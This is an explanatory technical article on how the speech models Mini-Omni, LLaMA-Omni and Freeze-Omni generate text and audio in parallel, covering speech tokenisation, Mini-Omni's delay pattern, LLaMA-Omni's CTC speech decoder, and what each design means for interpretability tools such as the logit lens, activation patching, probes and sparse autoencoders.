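# Parallel text and audio decoding in Mini-Omni, LLaMA-Omni and Freeze-Omni, and what it means for interpretability

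## What a text model needs in order to speak, and the tools for looking inside it

Mini-Omni, LLaMA-Omni and Freeze-Omni are three speech models from 2024 that hold spoken conversations. Each is built around a large language model trained on text, called the backbone. Added parts feed speech into the backbone and turn its answers into sound. Mini-Omni comes from the company Inspirai and Tsinghua University, LLaMA-Omni from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Freeze-Omni mainly from Tencent. All three produce a written answer and a spoken one at nearly the same time, which is called parallel text and audio decoding. They differ in how much speech training is allowed to change the backbone.

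That difference matters for interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Researchers developed most interpretability tools on text models. Whether those tools still work after speech is added to a text model depends on which weights (the model's learned numbers) the speech training changed, and on which part of the system produces the sound.

### From typed answers to spoken ones

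A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. Xie and Wu (2024), in *Mini-Omni*, write the probability of a whole text $Y$ of $t$ tokens as a product of these steps:

$$p(Y)=\prod_{i=1}^{t} p(y_i \mid y_1,\ldots,y_{i-1})$$

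This kind of generation is autoregressive, meaning that each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a longer sequence takes proportionally more steps. The formula doesn't require the tokens to be text, so the same method can generate sound if sound can be represented as a sequence of discrete tokens.

The simplest way to give such a model a voice is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribes what the user said, the language model answers in text, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud. ChatGPT's Voice Mode worked this way until 2024. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), users waited 2.8 seconds on average for a reply with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4 received only the transcript, so it had no information about tone, background noise or the presence of several speakers, and its written output could not be turned into laughter or singing. GPT-4o, which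 OpenAI announced on 13 May 2024, replaced the three models with a single network trained on text, images and audio together. It answered in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at best. OpenAI did not publish the design, and all three teams cite GPT-4o as the model they wanted to build an open counterpart to.

Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, add a third drawback, compounding errors. If the recogniser gets a word wrong, the language model receives the wrong word as if the user had typed it. They still call the cascade a strong baseline for many tasks, and it is attractive for interpretability research because the backbone is unchanged and all its input and output is readable text.

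The argument from delay is also less clear-cut than the Voice Mode figures suggest. In *LLaMA-Omni*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2024) timed two systems that kept half of the cascade, each pairing a model that accepts speech and answers in text with a commercial synthesiser that starts reading before the text is complete. Both could begin speaking in under 300 milliseconds, close to LLaMA-Omni's own minimum of 236, although at that setting pauses opened between the words and the speech slowed sharply. SpeechGPT, an earlier system that uses a single network, took more than 4.5 seconds because it first writes a transcript of the question, then the text answer, and only then the speech. The delay comes from finishing one sequence before starting the next, so merging the modules does not by itself save time.

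Xie and Wu report that training a model to reason directly in audio, without text, often gave incoherent output. Mini-Omni therefore generates text and audio together, with the text slightly ahead so that it can guide the audio. LLaMA-Omni and Freeze-Omni also produce a text answer, and they start the speech before that answer is finished.

OpenAI's GPT-Live, a later commercial system, goes further. Its voice model receives and produces audio at the same time and passes harder questions to a separate frontier model in the background, as Uberti and Malkani (2026) describe in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*.

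### How sound becomes tokens

Digital speech at a common quality is a list of 24,000 numbers per second, far too long a sequence for a language model to generate one number at a time. A codec compresses it. Its encoder turns each short stretch of sound, a frame, into a vector $x$. A quantiser then looks up the closest entry in a codebook, a numbered list of $V$ vectors $c_1,\ldots,c_V$. In the notation of Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens*:

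$$q(x)=\arg\min_{i}\ \lVert x-c_i\rVert^2$$

The number $q(x)$ is the token. To turn tokens back into sound, the codec's decoder looks up the vector for each number and reconstructs the waveform from the sequence of vectors. With a codebook of 1,024 entries, each token carries 10 bits, since $2^{10}=1024$.

Freeze-Omni uses a codec with one such codebook at 40 tokens per second, or 400 bits per second, which is very little for speech. In *Freeze-Omni*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) justify this choice by saying that their system has to produce only a few voices.

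Richer sound needs more bits, but each extra bit doubles the size of a codebook, so many codecs use several codebooks in a row. The first gives a rough version of the frame, each later one encodes the error that remains, and the decoder adds the chosen vectors together. This is called residual vector quantisation. *SNAC* (Siuzdak, Grötschla and Lanzendörfer, 2024) also runs its codebooks at different rates, so that the coarse description changes slowly and the fine one quickly. The speech version of SNAC has three codebooks of 4,096 entries each, at 12, 23 and 47 tokens per second.

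Mini-Omni generates SNAC tokens, and Xie and Wu count seven layers of them. The number most likely comes from SNAC's speeds, which double from one codebook to the next: in the time of one coarse token, the codec emits two middle ones and four fine ones, seven in all. (SNAC's version for general audio has four codebooks, which by the same count would give fifteen.)

Speech units come from a model such as HuBERT, which learns from unlabelled recordings and turns each frame of speech into a feature vector. A clustering algorithm sorts a large collection of these vectors into groups, and each frame's group number becomes its token. The units are not trained to reproduce the recording. According to *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025), codec tokens keep the speaker's identity and even the background noise, while clustered units mainly capture the linguistic content.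 Much of the literature calls the units "semantic tokens", but Arora and colleagues prefer "phonetic" because the units track speech sounds and do not typically carry meaning. LLaMA-Omni uses 1,000 clusters and merges runs of the same unit into one. Merging shortens the sequence but discards how long each sound lasted, so the network that turns units into a waveform has to predict the durations.

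Even so, all of these streams are much denser than text. In *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?*, Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026) found an average of 3.32 text tokens per second of speech in 960 hours of English audiobook recordings. The other rates below follow from each system's published settings. LLaMA-Omni's training responses averaged 553.6 units over 19.0 seconds.

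| Token stream | Codebooks | Tokens per second | Multiple of the text rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | none | 3.3 | 1 |
| LLaMA-Omni's speech units, repeats merged | one list of 1,000 clusters | 29 | 9 |
| Freeze-Omni's codec tokens | 1 | 40 | 12 |
| SNAC's speech version, as in Mini-Omni | 3 | 82 | 25 |

The multiples are rough because people speak at different speeds and audiobooks are not conversation. The gap between units and codec tokens also exists within a single system. The text-to-speech model in *Speak, Read and Prompt* (2023) represents one second of audio as 25 units (before merging repeats) or as 150 codec tokens.

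Speech takes more tokens than text because codec tokens must together specify the pronunciation, pitch and timing that text leaves to whoever reads it aloud. Lowering the number of speech tokens per second soon reaches a limit. Ye and colleagues fed speech tokens into Qwen3-4B, a text model whose weights they kept fixed, and asked it for a transcript. With a codebook of 4,096 entries, errors rose sharply below 12.5 tokens per second. A codebook of 262,144 entries only lowered that limit to about 6 tokens per second.

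They then split each frame's token into many small parts, so that every frame rate could carry the same 600 bits per second. Transcription was worst at the highest and lowest rates and best between 4 and 12.5 frames per second. Spoken question answering peaked at 4.17, close to the rate of text. They attribute this to long, repetitive sequences disrupting a model used to dense text. The finding is for Qwen3-4B with discrete input tokens, whereas LLaMA-Omni and Freeze-Omni feed their backbones continuous vectors, about 10 and 12.5 per second, so it applies to them only loosely. But it does show that one spoken word normally occupies several positions in the backbone, which complicates the use of some of the tools below.

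### The tools and what each one assumes

All three backbones are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. At every position in the sequence a transformer holds a vector, the hidden state, and each layer adds something to it. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the state after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

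where $F_\ell$ is the computation of that layer. The running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. This output layer is the text head. An audio head is the same kind of layer with audio tokens as its vocabulary.

Because layers add to the stream and do not replace it, one can take the state halfway up and pass it through the final output layer early. This is the logit lens:

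$$\hat{y}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}$ is the model's final normalisation, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If "Paris" climbs from hundredth place to first at layer 14, that layer may well be where the model retrieves the fact. The lens needs no training, but it assumes that the output layer is known and that the intermediate state is already in roughly the format that layer takes as input. The second assumption often fails in early layers, where the lens returns gibberish. The tuned lens fixes this by training a small correction for each layer, but this ties the tool to the model that supplied the training data. For speech, the first assumption needs care. A model with several output heads provides several lenses on the same hidden state, and if a separate network produces the sound, no single matrix maps the state to an audio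 token.

Activation patching tests causes. A researcher runs the model on one input that yields the answer of interest ("The Eiffel Tower is in", answer "Paris") and on another that does not ("The Colosseum is in"). During the second run, the researcher overwrites one hidden state, or the output of one component, with its value from the first. With $P$ as the probability of "Paris", the effect is

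$$\text{effect}=\frac{P_{\text{patched}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value near 1 means that the copied piece was enough to bring the answer back. Patching requires no fitting, so it works on any set of weights. It does require comparable positions in the two runs, so the vector at position five must play the same part in both. With text, this is easy to arrange by choosing prompts of equal length. Two recordings of the same sentence seldom line up frame by frame, and a recording never lines up one to one with its transcript. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) applied these tools to the speech recognisers Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, using white noise as the second input. This avoids the alignment problem because noise has no words to align, but the experiment then shows which components the model needs and little about what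 each one carries.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a single linear layer $Wh+b$, trained to read some property from hidden states, such as a word's part of speech or a speaker's sex. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the state but not that the model uses it, a limitation van Duijn and colleagues call the causal gap. Glazer and colleagues averaged a speech encoder's hidden states across frames before probing, which gives one vector per recording regardless of length but loses any information about when something happened.

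Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for properties that nobody has named in advance. A model seems to store more concepts than its hidden state has dimensions, so single coordinates rarely mean one thing. An SAE takes a hidden state $x$ and rewrites it as a much longer list of features $c$, most of them zero, from which it must rebuild the original as $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert c\rVert_1$$

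The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. When training goes well, many of the features correspond to concepts a person can name.

A steering vector changes a model's behaviour directly. The researcher adds a direction $v$ to the hidden state, $h' = h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to compute $v$ is to take the average hidden state over prompts that show some behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that do not.

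Probes, SAEs, steering vectors and the tuned lens all depend on the weights that produced their training data. If later training changes the hidden states, a direction that meant "polite" may come to mean something slightly different, or nothing. These tools also depend, less obviously, on the kind of input. An SAE trained on the states of a text model has only been fitted to states produced by text. Freezing the backbone keeps its weights unchanged during training, but the inputs can still differ, because the vectors from a speech encoder need not resemble the embedding of any written word.

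### Three positions on attaching speech

The three systems process input speech in much the same way. A speech encoder turns the recording into vectors, and an adaptor maps them into the backbone's text embedding space, usually shortening the sequence as well. The systems differ in what they do with the backbone and in what produces the sound.

Mini-Omni trains one shared network, in which the text head and the audio heads take the same hidden state as input. The last stage of training can update every weight in the model, so the same layers compute both the content of the answer and its sound.

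In LLaMA-Omni, a small, separate speech decoder reads the backbone's hidden states and turns them into speech units. Fang and colleagues first fine-tune the backbone to answer spoken questions in text. They then freeze it and train only the decoder, so adding speech output does not change the backbone further.

Freeze-Omni keeps the text model's weights frozen throughout training. Wang and colleagues argue that almost nobody can collect spoken conversations on the scale of a text model's training data, and that fine-tuning on less makes the model forget some of its abilities. Like LLaMA-Omni's speech decoder, Freeze-Omni's takes hidden states as input, along with the text tokens, so the two systems differ more in whether the text model was fine-tuned than in where the decoder attaches.

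Only Mini-Omni has to generate several layers of codec tokens in parallel. It uses a delay pattern, in which the text token comes first and the seven audio layers follow, each one step behind the last, so that finer detail can build on coarser tokens that already exist. LLaMA-Omni and Freeze-Omni do not need this schedule because their decoders each emit a single stream, of speech units in LLaMA-Omni and of codec tokens from one codebook in Freeze-Omni.

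## Mini-Omni predicts text and audio from one network

Mini-Omni joins text and speech more tightly than the other two systems. Its backbone, Qwen2-0.5B, is a text model with half a billion weights, and the same 24 transformer layers that choose the words of an answer also help choose the codec tokens for its sound. Xie and Wu chose this design because reasoning directly in audio had produced incoherent results, whereas a text model can already reason in text. Once the words exist, producing the audio is ordinary speech synthesis, which is much easier than working out an answer in sound. A cascade also produces the words first, using two separate models, but Xie and Wu wanted text and audio to come out of the same forward pass, meaning one trip of the input through all the layers, so that the voice could start after the first few words.

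### One generation step

A recording first passes through the encoder of Whisper-small, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, which produces one vector for every 20 milliseconds of sound. A two-layer adaptor maps each vector to the 896 numbers that the backbone takes as input. The adaptor does not shorten the sequence, so a ten-second question fills about 500 positions in Mini-Omni, compared with roughly 100 in LLaMA-Omni and 125 in Freeze-Omni.

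Each position has eight slots, one for text and seven for audio. While the model takes in a question, the adapted Whisper vector fills all seven audio slots and a padding token fills the text slot. While it answers, the slots hold the eight tokens from the previous step. In both cases the model averages the eight vectors into one before the first layer. For a step $s$ of the answer, this gives

$$x_s=\frac{1}{8}\Big(E[t_s]+\sum_{k=1}^{7}E[a^{(k)}_s]\Big)$$

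where $t_s$ is the text token, $a^{(k)}_s$ is the token in audio stream $k$, and $E$ looks up a token's vector in a table that text and audio share. The layers turn $x_s$ into a hidden state $h_s$. In the version of the model that Xie and Wu released, eight output heads then read that state:

$$p(t_{s+1})=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_s)W_T\big),\qquad p(a^{(k)}_{s+1})=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_s)W_k\big)$$

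The text head scores 152,000 entries. Each audio head scores 4,160, made up of the codec's 4,096 tokens and 64 spare entries for markers such as padding and end of audio. The program takes one token from each head, feeds all eight tokens back into the network, and repeats.

Because of the averaging, the backbone no longer receives the plain word vectors Qwen2 was trained on. Even when Mini-Omni outputs only text, the average includes padding vectors from the seven audio slots. These add a constant offset, which training can probably compensate for. When Mini-Omni generates speech, the seven audio vectors change at every step, so the same word reaches the first layer in a different mixture each time.

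Xie and Wu train both kinds of output with one loss. For $m$ examples, where example $j$ has the input $X_j$ and $n_j$ steps of text $T$ and audio $A$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j}\log P\big(T_{i,j},A_{i,j}\mid T_{<i,j},A_{<i,j},X_j\big)$$

The paper calls this formula a negative log-likelihood but prints it without the minus sign. Within a step, each head predicts its token without access to the other heads' choices. The logarithm therefore splits into eight unweighted terms, one for text and seven for audio. These counts do not show how strongly each term affects the network.

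### Three codebooks, seven streams

Xie and Wu mention eight layers in one place and seven token layers in another, although SNAC has only three codebooks. Seven of the layers are audio and the eighth is text. In an example from the codec's documentation, Siuzdak and colleagues turn one second of speech into 12 coarse tokens, 24 middle ones and 48 fine ones. Each coarse token therefore comes with two middle tokens and four fine ones, which supports the previous section's count of seven. Mini-Omni gives each of these seven tokens its own stream, so all the streams advance at the coarse rate.

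Below, "frame" means the stretch of sound that one coarse token covers. SNAC's published token rates imply about 11.7 frames per second, so each frame lasts about 85 milliseconds.

### The delay pattern

A model could generate seven tokens per frame in two obvious ways. It could generate them one at a time in a single flattened sequence, so that each token depends on all the earlier ones, but 100 frames would then take 700 steps. Generating all seven at once would take only 100 steps, but the heads would choose a frame's fine tokens before its coarse token was known, so the tokens might be inconsistent with each other.

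The delay pattern is a compromise that Xie and Wu take from MusicGen, a 2023 music generator. Each stream starts one step after the previous one. MusicGen's streams all carry audio, and Mini-Omni adds a text stream at the front. In the table, numbers in the text row identify text tokens, and numbers in the audio rows identify the frame each audio token belongs to.

| Stream | Step 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
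|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Audio 1 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Audio 2 | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Audio 3 | – | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Audio 4 | – | – | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Audio 5 | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Audio 6 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Audio 7 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | 2 |

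At step $s$, audio stream $k$ holds a token of frame $s-k$. Frame 1 is complete after step 8, and each later step completes one more frame, so 100 frames take 107 steps. To keep pace with playback, the model needs about 12 steps per second, whereas a flattened sequence would need 82. The released program waits until four frames are ready, at step 11, and then plays the first third of a second of speech.

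When the model predicts a frame's token for stream 5, that frame's tokens for streams 1 to 4 are already in the context, as they would be in a flattened sequence. The drawback is that the model starts each new frame before the most recent ones are complete. When it predicts the first token of frame 50, the last frame with all seven tokens is frame 43, about 0.6 seconds earlier, and frames 44 to 49 are still missing some of their detail.

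From step 8 on, each position mixes tokens from seven different frames, which together span about 0.6 seconds and can easily cover more than one speech sound. An interpretability researcher therefore has to pick a stream before asking what sound is at a position. This is one complication in applying the logit lens to eight heads.

### The text finishes long before the voice

A word and its sound line up only briefly, though the table may suggest otherwise. The text stream adds one token per step, but English speech uses only about 3.3 text tokens per second (the audiobook average from the previous section), or one for every three and a half frames. One hundred frames last about 8.5 seconds and contain roughly 28 text tokens, so the text is complete around step 28. For the other 79 steps or so, the program pads the text slot while the audio catches up. The fourteenth text token, for example,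 appears at step 14, and the audio reaches it at about step 50.

For most of the answer, the current input does not contain the word being spoken. The network has to retrieve it from an earlier position through attention, the part of a transformer layer that copies information between positions. It also has to track how far through the text the speech has got, since nothing in the schedule marks which text token belongs to which frame. Mini-Omni probably has attention heads whose focus moves along the text by one token every three or four steps. If they exist, they would be good targets for activation patching, because disturbing them should make the voice skip or repeat words without changing the written answer.

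### Where the six extra layers sit

Xie and Wu also describe a speech-synthesis adaptor made of six more transformer layers. In the released code, these come after the backbone's 24 layers. The text head takes the hidden state after layer 24, as it did in Qwen2, while the audio path continues through the six extra layers and then through its own normalisation and output matrix.

The public model doesn't include these layers. Its loading code turns them off, and all eight heads read the state after layer 24. The paper's version and the public version would therefore suit different experiments. In the paper's version, six layers are used only for speech. They can't affect the current step's text token, and they can influence later text only through the audio tokens fed back into the input. In the public version, no layer is used only for speech, and the model predicts the next text token and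 seven audio tokens from a single vector of 896 numbers.

### Three training stages

In the first stage, Xie and Wu freeze the backbone and train only the two adaptors, one for speech input and the other made of six layers that help turn text into sound. They use recordings with transcripts to train both speech recognition and speech synthesis. In the second stage, they freeze the adaptors and train the backbone to answer spoken questions in text. In the last stage, they unfreeze all the weights and train on all the data together, including spoken answers.

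"All the weights" probably means the backbone, adaptors and heads. The released program loads the standard Whisper-small encoder and the standard SNAC codec, which it could not do if training had changed either. The public version lacks the six speech layers, so it is less clear which output-side parts the first stage trained in that version.

The speech recognition data come to about 8,000 hours. For the final stage, Xie and Wu built VoiceAssistant-400K, about 400,000 assistant-style exchanges meant to make the answers suitable for speaking aloud. They argue that the order of the stages protects the backbone, because the adaptors have mostly learned to connect speech to text before the backbone's weights change. This is plausible, but training still changes those weights in stages two and three, so a probe or steering vector made for Qwen2-0.5B may not work on Mini-Omni.

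### Batch parallel decoding

Even with the delay pattern, Xie and Wu noticed that the model gave simpler answers when it spoke than when it only wrote. They suspect the small backbone or a shortage of audio data. To improve the spoken answers, they use batch parallel decoding, which runs the same question through the model twice in parallel. One run produces text and audio, and the other produces only text. At every step, the program keeps the audio tokens from the first run and the text token from the second, and discards the first run's text. It then feeds the kept text token back into both runs. The first run also gets its own audio tokens back, while the text-only run gets padding in its audio slots, so generated speech never enters its context. The second run adds little time, because a graphics processor handles two short sequences almost as fast as one.

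The two runs use the same weights and the same question, but they differ in the marker that selects speech output and in the audio tokens that accumulate afterwards. These differences are enough to make the text worse, so results about the text head in writing mode may not hold when the model is speaking.

The substitution is also a rough experiment on how the audio depends on the text. In the training data, the audio of an answer reads out its text. A network could learn to do this by attending to the text tokens already written, or by working out the answer internally and passing it to both the text and audio heads. Both methods produce the same speech in normal use, but under batch parallel decoding they would produce different speech whenever the writing run chooses different words from the speaking run. Xie and Wu report that batch parallel decoding makes the spoken answers almost as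 good as the written ones. That would be hard to explain if the audio followed the answer the speaking run had worked out internally, so the text tokens in the context seem to govern what the voice says.

The evidence for this has gaps. Xie and Wu rely on examples and do not count how often the two texts differed, or how often the voice followed the new text when they did. The substituted tokens also change every later hidden state in the speaking run. Once that run has "The capital of France is" in its context, it will probably predict "Paris" on its own, and the audio could depend on that prediction as much as on the written word. A cleaner test would replace a single word with a wrong one, such as "Lyon", after the sentence is complete but before the voice reaches that word. The substitution also tests only the choice of words. Speed, emphasis and tone may depend on the recorded question,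 on earlier audio tokens or only on the trained weights, which matters for attempts to steer models with parallel streams.

Gong (2026), in *MiniMind-O Technical Report*, measured how closely Mini-Omni's voice matches its text. Gong gave the model 20 typed questions and asked for one short sentence in reply. A speech recogniser transcribed the spoken answers, and Gong compared each transcript with the text the model had written. The character error rate was 1.0% and the word error rate was 1.9%. Eighteen of the 20 answers had no character errors, and the largest error came from the number of planets in the solar system, where the recogniser may have just written a numeral differently. No answer was longer than 30 words, so the test doesn't cover longer answers, where mismatches would be most likely because the voice falls further behind the text and the network has to retrieve each word from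 further back.

### Recognition scores and missing reasoning scores

The only benchmark in the Mini-Omni paper is speech recognition. On LibriSpeech test-clean, a standard set of clearly read audiobook recordings, Mini-Omni has a word error rate of 4.5%, against 3.4% for Whisper-small. Both use the same encoder, so the comparison is roughly between Whisper's own decoder and Mini-Omni's adaptor and backbone. An error rate about one percentage point higher is a good result for a general language model that learned to transcribe as one task among several. It shows that information about the spoken words reaches the text head, but the benchmark doesn't measure the quality of the voice or the answers.

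Xie and Wu offer only case studies of the model's reasoning, and they remark that it reasons somewhat less well in speech than in text. They also say that their method preserves the original model's language ability with minimal degradation. They report no text benchmark before and after training to support this, although it's the claim that matters most for anyone hoping to reuse what is known about Qwen2.

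Mini-Omni does poorly on later reasoning tests, but they don't show how much speech training is to blame. *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports results on Spoken-MQA, a set of 2,269 spoken arithmetic questions and word problems. Mini-Omni answered 1.7% correctly, LLaMA-Omni 16.8% and Freeze-Omni 33.3%. The system with the frozen backbone did best and the one with the fully trained backbone did worst, but their sizes also differ. LLaMA-Omni and Freeze-Omni have backbones more than ten times as large as Mini-Omni's. The table hides this by listing Mini-Omni with 7 billion weights, about fourteen times its true size. SLAM-Omni, another speech model with half a billion weights, scored 1.1%. Size can't be the whole explanation either, since Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion weights, scored only 0.2%. The results don't include the original Qwen2-0.5B's score on the same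 questions in writing, which is needed to tell how much arithmetic ability Mini-Omni lost in speech training.

### Successors that separate speech again

Xie and Wu followed Mini-Omni with Mini-Omni2, a model of the same size that adds vision and lets the user interrupt it while it speaks. In Gong's test, its speech differed from its text a little more often, with a character error rate of 3.7%. Most of the errors came from two answers containing numbers, one about the speed of light and the other about the number of planets.

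Mini-Omni-Reasoner shares Mini-Omni's first author and builds on its code, but it uses separate networks for text and audio. A language model called the Thinker, which starts from the weights of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, produces text, and a Talker turns that text into SNAC tokens. The new idea is to mix unspoken reasoning into the text stream. The Thinker generates two tokens of the spoken answer, then eight tokens of reasoning that the user never hears, and repeats this pattern. A 3-billion-weight model generates around 100 tokens per second on an ordinary graphics processor, which leaves about 20 per second for the answer. That is still several times faster than anyone speaks, so the reasoning doesn't make the listener wait longer.

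The model may speak an answer before its reasoning has reached one. Xie and colleagues address this through the training data, which consists of three million spoken maths problems. The spoken part of each solution opens with filler to buy time, while the reasoning starts on the calculation at once. A GPT model then checks the interleaved text and removes examples in which a result is spoken before it has been derived. The finished model scores 68.6% on Spoken-MQA, compared with 63.7% for the original Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, and its spoken answers average 43 words, down from 116. It is hard to say how much of the gain is due to the interleaving, because the model also had a lot of extra training on mathematics.

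This gives researchers a written record of intermediate steps, which Mini-Omni lacks, alongside the spoken words. The program inserts the markers between reasoning and answer tokens, so it is clear which tokens are silent. As Xie and colleagues describe the design, the Talker works only from the answer tokens, so the reasoning can affect the sound only by changing them. The data check ensures that the reasoning comes before the answer, but the answer may not depend on it, because a model can write a derivation and reach its result another way. The training order also reverses Mini-Omni's last stage, because the whole Thinker is frozen while the Talker learns to speak.

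MiniMind-O, a model with about 0.1 billion weights by the independent researcher Jingyao Gong, keeps the delay pattern but moves it from the backbone to a four-layer Talker, so the backbone predicts only text. The Talker generates eight delayed streams, one for each codebook of the codec Mimi, which runs at 12.5 frames per second. It takes as input the backbone's hidden state after layer 3 of 8 and the audio tokens generated so far.

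Gong reads from the middle of the network because the last hidden state is shaped to fit the text output layer and pick the next text token, which makes it a noisy guide to sound. A very early state identifies the word but contains little of its context. For example, the Chinese character 地 is pronounced *de* or *di* depending on the sentence, so its embedding alone isn't enough to determine the pronunciation. Gong reports that taking the state from too deep in the network raised the Talker's error rate, but gives no figures.

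The public version of Mini-Omni reads its audio from the same final state that picks the text, which is the worst place to read it from if Gong is right. Yet in Gong's comparison, Mini-Omni's voice matched its text far better than MiniMind-O's did, with a character error rate of 1.0% against 9.6%. Mini-Omni is about five times larger, so the result doesn't refute Gong's argument, but it shows that a shared final state can support both text and audio well enough for short answers. Another of Gong's experiments suggests that producing audio requires a wide hidden state. Narrowing the Talker's hidden state from 768 numbers to 384 raised its error rate from 9.0% to 27.7%, even though the backbone was still supplying the content. Mini-Omni uses a state of 896 numbers for both audio and text.

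The most recent model in the family, described in *Mini-Omni3* (Xie, 2026), no longer outputs speech. It takes in audio continuously and decides every 0.4 seconds whether to respond. It answers in text, and a user who wants to hear the answers has to add a separate speech synthesiser.

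## LLaMA-Omni reads the language model's hidden states

LLaMA-Omni's backbone is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter text model from Meta. Unlike Mini-Omni's backbone, it produces only text, and a separate speech decoder generates the audio.

Fang and colleagues chose this division partly because it reduces the training needed. A strong text model can already follow instructions, so the decoder only has to learn how to pronounce the answers. Training used 200,000 spoken questions with spoken answers and took about 65 hours on four graphics cards. Nobody had to mark which stretch of sound belongs to which word, because the decoder learns that alignment during training. It also predicts many units at once, so producing text and speech together takes only slightly longer than producing text alone.

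All the recordings are synthetic. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a larger text model, rewrote existing written instructions to sound spoken, adding an occasional "hey" or "um", and wrote short answers without lists or brackets. Speech synthesisers then read out the questions in a male or female voice and all the answers in one standard voice. This produced 418 hours of questions and 1,058 hours of answers. Fang and colleagues describe their data as several orders of magnitude smaller than Mini-Omni's and Moshi's. This exaggerates the difference from Mini-Omni, whose training data are probably less than ten times as large.

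### From a recording to a written answer

The encoder of Whisper-large-v3, which stays frozen throughout, turns the user's recording into 50 vectors per second. The adaptor joins every five consecutive vectors end to end:

$$h'_i = h_{5(i-1)+1}\oplus h_{5(i-1)+2}\oplus\cdots\oplus h_{5i}$$

Here $\oplus$ means concatenation, which joins the vectors end to end and keeps all their values. Two linear layers, with a simple nonlinearity between them, then map each concatenated vector into the backbone's input space. This leaves ten positions per second. The average question in the training data lasts 7.5 seconds, so it takes up about 75 positions, while its text is only 22 tokens long.

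These vectors go into an ordinary Llama chat prompt. A written system message comes before them, and a written request to answer the questions in the user's speech comes after. The backbone therefore receives speech vectors surrounded by familiar text tokens. It never writes a transcript of the question. It writes the answer directly, one token at a time, and learns to do so from the usual text loss:

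$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLM}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log P\big(y_i\mid \mathcal{P}(S),\,y_{<i}\big)$$

where $S$ is the sequence of speech vectors, $\mathcal{P}(S)$ is the prompt containing it, and $y_1,\ldots,y_M$ is the written answer.

### Twenty-five copies of every state

For each answer token, the backbone produces a hidden state $c_i$, from which the text head predicts that token. The speech side takes the same state and copies it 25 times:

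$$\hat{c}_j=c_{\lceil j/25\rceil}$$

An answer of 40 tokens becomes a sequence of 1,000 vectors. The speech decoder processes them with two transformer layers of the same design as Llama's, each 4,096 numbers wide. It then labels each vector with either one of the 1,000 speech units or a blank, written ε. The decoder has 425 million weights, far fewer than its backbone but close to the number in Mini-Omni's entire language model.

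The 25 copies of a state are identical, so the decoder can label them differently only by their position in the sequence. The decoder's attention is causal, so each copy can draw on earlier copies but not later ones. This lets the decoder start before the text is complete.

The training answers average about 14 speech units per text token, so 25 copies leave spare positions, which repeated labels and blanks fill. If a long word needs more than 25 units, some of them can spill over into the next token's copies.

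### How CTC finds the alignment

The training data contain the right units for each answer but do not specify which copy should produce which unit. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) solves this with a rule $\beta$ that collapses a long row of labels into a shorter sequence. The rule first merges neighbouring labels that are the same and then deletes the blanks. Fang and colleagues give this example:

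$$[1,1,2,\epsilon,\epsilon,2,3]\;\rightarrow\;[1,2,\epsilon,2,3]\;\rightarrow\;[1,2,2,3]$$

The two 1s merge because they are adjacent, but both 2s remain because a blank separates them. Without the blanks, the row $[1,1,2,2,3]$ would collapse to $[1,2,3]$.

Many rows collapse to the same result. For seven labels and the target $[1,2,2,3]$, there are 45 of them. CTC accepts every one, and the loss adds up their probabilities:

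$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CTC}}=-\log\sum_{A\in\beta^{-1}(Y)}\;\prod_{j=1}^{25M}P(a_j\mid O)$$

Here $Y$ is the correct unit sequence, $O$ is the decoder's output, $A$ is one row of labels $a_1,a_2,\ldots$, and $\beta^{-1}(Y)$ is the set of all rows that collapse to $Y$. The decoder can place the units at any positions, as long as they come in the right order.

The doubled 2 in the example illustrates the rule, but LLaMA-Omni's targets never contain such a pair, because data preparation merges repeated units. In this system, the blank mainly lets a copy add no unit to the output. The vocoder, the network that turns units into a waveform, predicts how long each sound lasts, so the number of copies that share a label doesn't determine the length.

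The product in the formula treats the labels as independent given the hidden states. To produce speech, the program takes the most probable label for each copy and collapses the row. This is fast because the decoder can pick all the labels in parallel, but it also means that its choice of each unit can't depend on which neighbouring units it picks.

### Speaking in chunks

After each new text token, the program copies the latest hidden state, runs the speech decoder and counts the unplayed units. Once the count reaches the chunk size, it sends those units to the vocoder and plays the result while the backbone continues generating text. Ten units are about a third of a second of speech, and one or two text tokens usually produce that many.

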